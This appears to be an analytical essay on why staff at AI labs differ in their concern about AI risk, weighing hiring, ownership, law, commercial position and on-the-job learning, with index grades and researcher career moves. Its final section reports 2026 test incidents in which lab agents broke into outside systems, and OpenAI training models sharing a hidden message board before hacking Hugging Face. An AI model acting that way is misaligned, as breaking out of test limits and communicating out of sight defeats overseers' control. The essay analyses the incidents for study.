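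According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later. That summary doesn't fit David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI and wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a slowdown negotiated in the near future.

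Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed the letter while working at Anthropic. Coxon resigned within two months and Hubinger stayed, so no one could have told from their signatures which of them would leave.

In a signed comment, Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Benjamin De Kraker effectively lost his job at xAI over a ranking of coding models. These are only two cases, but they suggest that outsiders can learn much more about staff opinion at Google than at xAI.

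### Letters on other subjects

Despite Google's low signing rate, an earlier letter in 2026 suggests that its staff are not passive. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it withdrew certain safeguards on classified work. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google.

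Google's staff outnumbered OpenAI's by roughly seven to one on that letter, while OpenAI's outnumbered Google's by almost two to one on *Pacing the Frontier*. Beliefs about AI risk are unlikely to have reversed in a few months. The letters had different organisers and probably spread through different groups of friends. Their subjects also differed, and someone could care a great deal about military work but very little about losing control of AI, or vice versa.

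About half of those who signed the earlier letter withheld their names, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff may have thought it was more dangerous to oppose the Pentagon, a possible customer of both employers, than to sign something OpenAI had helped to write.

Letters from companies are even less useful for judging staff opinion. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Nvidia's chief executive persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a statement in favour of open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI backed both letters within a week, although an open model that turns out to be dangerous can't be withdrawn once it's released. The two positions aren't contradictory, but OpenAI's support for both shows how readily a company can sign a text that commits it to very little.

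### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score out of 4.3.

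Scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), show how the companies have changed.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | F | Yes |
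| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | F | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | No |

OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, so the top three companies rank in the same order as they do by signing rate. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two sources overlap. Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, is one of the seven reviewers. Openness also raises a company's index score, and a company that encourages staff to talk about danger will probably disclose more about its safety work.

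Openness also affects the lowest scores. The four lowest went to Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, which didn't answer the questionnaire. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and not answering also leaves reviewers with less evidence on the others. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is difficult to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It also admits that its method may undervalue safety culture, which a comparison of hiring most needs to measure.

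The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers was Zeng Yi, the Chinese academic who warned the UN about extinction. Alibaba and Z.ai did better than Meta on current harms, which are judged partly by standard tests of models. They did much worse on governance and safety frameworks, where reviewers look for published documents. The report attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the rules they work under, not to leadership of their own, and criticises relying on government guidance alone as "complete passivity". A Chinese company could reply that it has to follow binding rules, while American companies assess themselves.

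xAI's score fell substantially. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and found no procedure linking breaches of xAI's risk limits to its release decisions. These findings support what former employees told The Verge, though the reviewers may have relied on some of the same press reports. On safety frameworks alone, xAI scored slightly higher than Alibaba and Z.ai because it had at least published one.

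Meta's improvement suggests that its new safety policy was substantive. But according to the report, Meta was also actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. If so, more people at Meta may be worried than the 62 signatures suggest, and we can learn little from the absence of public complaints about its safety work.

Anthropic got the highest grade, but it was only a C+. For existential safety, the area closest to its mission, it got a D+, the same as OpenAI. The report criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* likewise said that no company could easily slow down alone. Mission screening may have given Anthropic the most worried staff of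 any large lab, but it didn't stop the company from backing away from this promise.

### Published policies and the overall record

In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, listed 12 companies that had published policies for handling severe risks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The list included Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but no Chinese company. It also included two companies from outside the West, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so the gap is specific to China.

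The ratings in the last column of the table below apply only to the evidence about what staff believe. The evidence about a company's policy or conduct may be much better.

| Lab | Hiring filter | What staff have said in public | Published policy on severe risks | Evidence on staff opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Culture interview about the mission for every role | 533 signatures on the first day; Coxon and Hubinger warned of extinction | Yes, with a weakened promise to pause | Fair: many people, but self-selected |
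| xAI | Exceptional ability and extreme effort; loyalty is mostly an inference | No signatures; anonymous former staff complained about safety | Yes, with lenient limits | Weak: dissent can cost people their jobs |
| Meta | A record of building leading models, attracted by very large pay | 62 signatures, including the chief scientist's | Yes, and it now covers loss of control | Weak: few signatures, many from safety specialists |
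| DeepSeek | Ability and passion, mostly in young researchers | Chen Deli warned about jobs; nothing known on extinction | No, apart from China's domestic commitments | Very weak: staff rarely speak in public |
| ByteDance | Strong new PhDs, with veterans in some senior posts | Its Seed lab announced research on deceptive and uncontrolled agents | Not on METR's list | Very weak: a company announcement, not staff opinion |
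| Alibaba | Graduates at first, then senior outsiders as well | Nothing known on catastrophic risk | No, apart from China's domestic commitments | Very weak |
| Tencent | Senior recruits from OpenAI; little known about other staff | Nothing known on catastrophic risk | Not on METR's list | Very weak |
| Moonshot | Not established | Nothing known on catastrophic risk | Not on METR's list | Very weak |

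## Whether hiring or something else explains the differences

Anthropic interviews applicants about its mission, and its staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at the highest rate. xAI isn't known to ask applicants about AI risk, and nobody there signed. Hiring could explain the difference, but so could the owners' opinions, the law, each lab's commercial position, or what people learn after they join. Several of these could contribute. We can test each alternative to hiring by asking what we would expect to see if it explained the whole difference.

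### Owners

If owners decided everything, a lab's public position would change when its owner changed his mind, and stay the same when its staff changed.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, after years of feuding. The labs couldn't have replaced their staff that quickly, so a change in staff can't explain the sudden shift.

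Staff may still have made the decision easier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman had earlier told reporters in Washington that the employees' letter was "very important". Endorsing a slowdown is less risky for a chief executive who knows that many of his senior researchers want the option.

Meta's owner and its chief scientist disagreed publicly on 28 July, the day the letter appeared. Zuckerberg published a column in the Wall Street Journal calling it surprising that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom", while Shengjia Zhao signed the letter. Meta kept Zuckerberg's position on pacing. Staff at xAI seem to have had even less influence. *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*, The Decoder's article on what former employees told The Verge, includes the line "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

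The best counterexample is OpenAI in November 2023. Its board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff opinion can therefore decide who runs a lab, at least when nearly everyone agrees and a rival (here Microsoft) is ready to hire them all. However, the employees weren't choosing between views of AI risk, and many also had valuable shares to protect.

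Owners also decide how their labs screen applicants. If Dario Amodei's worry about AI led Anthropic to adopt its culture interview, then hiring is one way his opinion influences the staff's views, and it makes little sense to ask whether his opinion or hiring explains them.

### Law and politics

If law and politics determined what staff said about risk, staff at different labs in the same country would say similar things about it, however the labs hired. People who moved abroad would also change what they said about it.

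DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba recruit quite differently, yet no employee of any of them is known to have warned publicly about human extinction. Employees may be silent because they fear trouble with the authorities, or because people at all three companies aren't worried.

Researchers who leave China could help separate these possibilities. Qiao Siyuan, for example, moved from ByteDance to Meta in 2025. If people like him began discussing loss of control once they worked in California, that would suggest pressure in China had kept them quiet. Continued silence would be harder to interpret, because someone with relatives in China or plans to return might stay careful anywhere.

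Politics is a poor explanation for what American staff say. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. Yet more than a thousand lab employees signed a letter about losing control of AI, when following the political mood would have made them quieter. The law cannot explain the contrast between Anthropic and xAI either, because California's rules for frontier developers apply to both.

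### Commercial position

If commercial position explained all the differences, labs that were behind would stress speed no matter who worked there, and leading labs would be more willing to slow down. A lab's message would change as it moved ahead or fell behind, even if its staff stayed the same.

xAI and Meta broadly fit this. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told xAI's staff in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Former employees complained at about the same time that the company was stuck trying to catch up. Fortune (2025) described Meta's reorganisation of August 2025, a few months after the disappointing release of Llama 4, as "a bid for speed".

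In July 2026 Zuckerberg objected to long government reviews of new models, saying that 30 or 60 days was a meaningful amount of time in such a fast-moving field. Mint's report of the interview, *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it*, points out that Meta was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that a general limit on development speed could lock in their leads. The columnist Dave Lee, quoted in The Week's *Meta*, was harsher about Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for openness. He argued that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it has failed to build a competitive one.

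But DeepSeek is also behind the leading American labs, and its founder says his staff generally don't work overtime. Musk's company was behind too, yet he agreed with Amodei's call to pace the frontier, which Zuckerberg rejected.

Whether a slowdown helps a lagging lab depends on the rules. Suppose a lab is 12 months behind the leader. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the lab needs 24 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have advanced by then. If the rule forbids anyone to go beyond the leader's present level for a year, the lab catches up. A purely self-interested company could therefore support one proposal and oppose another. This makes the commercial explanation hard to refute, because it can account for Musk's answer as easily as for Zuckerberg's.

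### Learning on the job

If people adopted their employer's views after joining, new recruits would differ from their colleagues at first and resemble them later, and people who moved between labs with different views would change their own.

Some of the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that working at a lab changes people's expectations. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year earlier, but now gave Claude instructions and let it run the experiments. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, and still called the recent pace of progress a shock.

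These people were describing what they had learned from the technology, rather than adopting an employer's opinion. Anyone with access to equally good models could have had the same experience. This would make staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more alike, and might leave people at labs with weaker models less alarmed. xAI's coding tools were well behind its rivals' in early 2026, so its engineers may have had less reason to expect AI to automate their jobs. If so, the lab's commercial position would affect what its staff believed, without anyone pressing them to agree.

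### Researchers who changed employers

Tracking people who move between labs is a more direct test. If their views on risk stay the same, the labs probably hired people who already held those views, but if their views change to match each new employer's, the workplace probably influenced them.

John Schulman helped found OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and moved about six months later to Thinking Machines, where he is chief scientist. In May 2024, while still at OpenAI, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if AGI arrived much sooner than expected, labs might want to slow training and deployment until they could handle it safely. He said the large developers would probably have to coordinate, because otherwise a race could push them to compromise on safety. In July 2026 he wrote on the website of *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed it to help establish "common knowledge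 about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Schulman's view of risk seems to have changed very little across three employers. When he joined Anthropic, he said he wanted to focus more on alignment, which fits the idea that people choose labs that suit their existing concerns. But he then left for a startup that isn't known mainly for safety. His opinions were evidently acceptable at all three companies, so nobody could have told from them where he worked.

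Jan Leike is a clearer case of selection. He helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, and resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month, and was still there when he signed the letter two years later. His concern about safety was a reason for the move, so Anthropic did not have to persuade him that safety mattered.

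Zhao had worked at OpenAI since 2022 on ChatGPT's first training pipeline and on its reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta's Superintelligence Labs*. His public record from then is mostly technical, so there is little to compare with his later comments. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Zhao would set the new lab's research agenda and work directly with him and Alexandr Wang, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025). After a year in that role, Zhao did not share Zuckerberg's impatience with warnings. He wrote that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks", although he may have become worried while at Meta for reasons unrelated to the company.

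Lilian Weng's career is harder to interpret. She led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024 and then co-founded Thinking Machines. In 2026 she left the startup, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Axios cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The letter's signatories wanted to be able to slow down this kind of work. Weng may have become less worried, or she may think that someone who understands safety should do this work, but we can't determine which from her job title.

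Schulman and Leike kept much the same views after changing labs, Zhao didn't adopt his new employer's views, and Weng's are unclear. This is only weak evidence that the differences come from whom labs hire rather than how labs influence their staff. Even if half of all researchers who changed labs also changed their minds, four chosen at random would all keep their views one time in 16.

These four are also not a random sample. They are famous enough for journalists to report where they work, and famous researchers can easily find another job, so they have less need to fit in. Schulman and Leike would also have looked inconsistent if they had abandoned their public positions. An engineer two years out of university has neither fame nor public positions to defend, and may be much easier to influence.

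People also choose where they work. Leike moved to a lab that shared his concerns, so we can't tell whether working at a lab that dismissed them would have changed his mind.

A further difficulty is that the world changed between 2024 and 2026, both for people who stayed at their labs and for those who moved. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results on training reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague stayed at the office wondering how to alert others. By September 2026, having worked at OpenAI throughout, he believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

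A proper comparison would subtract the change in views among researchers who stayed at their lab from the change among those who moved to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share who were worried rose from 40% to 60% in two years among those who moved, and from 40% to 55% among similar colleagues who stayed. At most 5 of the 20 percentage points could then be due to the new workplace.

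Acquisitions would make the best test, because most of the people they bring in didn't choose their new employer. Someone could have asked Cursor's engineers about AI risk before SpaceX bought the company and asked them again a year later, including those who had left. If their answers had moved closer to those of xAI's staff, the workplace would be the likely cause. No such survey appears to exist.

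### xAI and Meta after their staff changed

xAI provides a test of whether a lab's position follows its staff, because all eleven of its co-founders left while Musk remained. If the founders' views had mattered much, xAI should have behaved differently once they had gone.

xAI wasn't especially careful while most of its co-founders were there. Nolan (2025) reported that when the company released Grok 4 in July 2025, it claimed to have tested the model but gave no details. That autumn, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the company had violated its own rules. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images began in late December, when eight of the eleven co-founders had not yet left.

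xAI has since published more about safety. At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) updated its framework for managing severe risks and stated that it complied with a new California law. A further version, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June, after the last founders had gone. It borrows its categories from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and adds harmful manipulation to the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In August the company released xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which includes tests of dangerous biological knowledge, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and honesty under pressure.

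The founders' departure probably didn't cause this improvement, since most of them were still at xAI when it wrote the December version. The law is a better explanation, because both versions refer to regulators' requirements. More paperwork is weak evidence of more caution. The June framework lists employee reports among the ways xAI learns of dangerous incidents, but employees who remember what happened to Benjamin De Kraker might hesitate to make them.

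Losing the founders might have made xAI less concerned about some dangers. Jimmy Ba had led both research and safety there (Nolan, 2026). When he left in February, he predicted that self-improving AI systems could arrive within twelve months (The Decoder, 2026). In its June framework, xAI calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". But companies often reuse old wording, and xAI still promises in the framework to train its models against deception and to test agents in isolated environments.

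The Future of Life Institute's grades don't show whether hiring explains the differences either. Between December 2025 and July 2026, eight of xAI's founders left and its score fell by 0.52 points. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 over the same period, although far fewer of its staff are known to have left. Whatever lowered DeepSeek's score might have lowered xAI's even if every founder had stayed.

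Meta's staff changed in a different way. It hired people from OpenAI and lost Yann LeCun and some of his colleagues. Its safety work grew afterwards. The recruits may have brought safety ideas with them, but laws and competitors' policies could also explain the growth.

Zuckerberg's own position changed much less. In a July 2025 essay, he wrote that Meta would be careful about which capabilities it released openly. 新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026) compares this essay with his column a year later and points out that he was calling for everyone to have access to superintelligence, which doesn't require Meta to release every model openly. In the column, he argued that the courts would become less fair if only one person could afford a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

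Zuckerberg has also said it is "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). That is a reasonable objection to building a single system to serve all of humanity, but it doesn't address the worry of Hubinger at Anthropic that developers might be unable to align a superintelligence with anyone.

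Meta's technical safety work changed at about the time its research staff changed, while its public position on the pace of AI development stayed close to its owner's. Specialists may have real influence over how a company tests a model but very little over whether it joins a slowdown. This is a guess, because there are only two labs to compare, and new laws, the SpaceX merger and rapid technical progress all came in the same period.

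### Worried staff and the 2026 test incidents

Even if hiring determines what staff believe, those beliefs may not make a lab safer. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered outside systems during tests. The four companies hire quite differently, and hundreds of their employees had signed a letter about losing control of AI.

Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that OpenAI discovered this only after its agents hacked Hugging Face. By then Pachocki had been thinking about machines smarter than people for three years. He and several hundred colleagues were concerned about such machines, but none of them found the message board before the hack.

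People who worry about superintelligence in general can still fail to check a particular test environment for a way out, and they can't stop a problem they haven't noticed. Time is another problem. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the letter that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition forces labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, even though most of the industry's leaders see an uncomfortably high chance of disaster.

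The incidents do not show that worried staff make no difference. Without them, there might have been many more break-ins, or the companies might have taken longer to notice. Counting incidents at each lab wouldn't tell us, because the number that becomes public depends on several things besides how safe the lab is:

**reported incidents = tests run × incidents per test × share detected × share disclosed**

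Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab runs 100,000 tests in a year and has ten incidents. It detects eight and reports them all. A careless lab runs 5,000 tests a year and has five incidents, which is ten times the rate. It detects one incident a year and reports half of those it detects, or one every two years on average. Anyone who compared only the reported totals would conclude that the careless lab was much safer.

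The kind of test also matters. A lab that gives its most capable agents difficult hacking tasks is more likely to see one break into a real company than a lab that only asks its chatbot questions. xAI and the Chinese labs are not on the list of four, possibly because they ran fewer such tests, had weaker agents, or did not notice or disclose incidents. Anthropic's hiring might also make its staff more willing to report embarrassing results. If so, mission screening would raise the number of known incidents at Anthropic even while it made the lab safer.

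To compare the labs fairly, outsiders would need to run the same tests on each lab's agents and publish the number of incidents per thousand. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, who could make this possible for those two companies.
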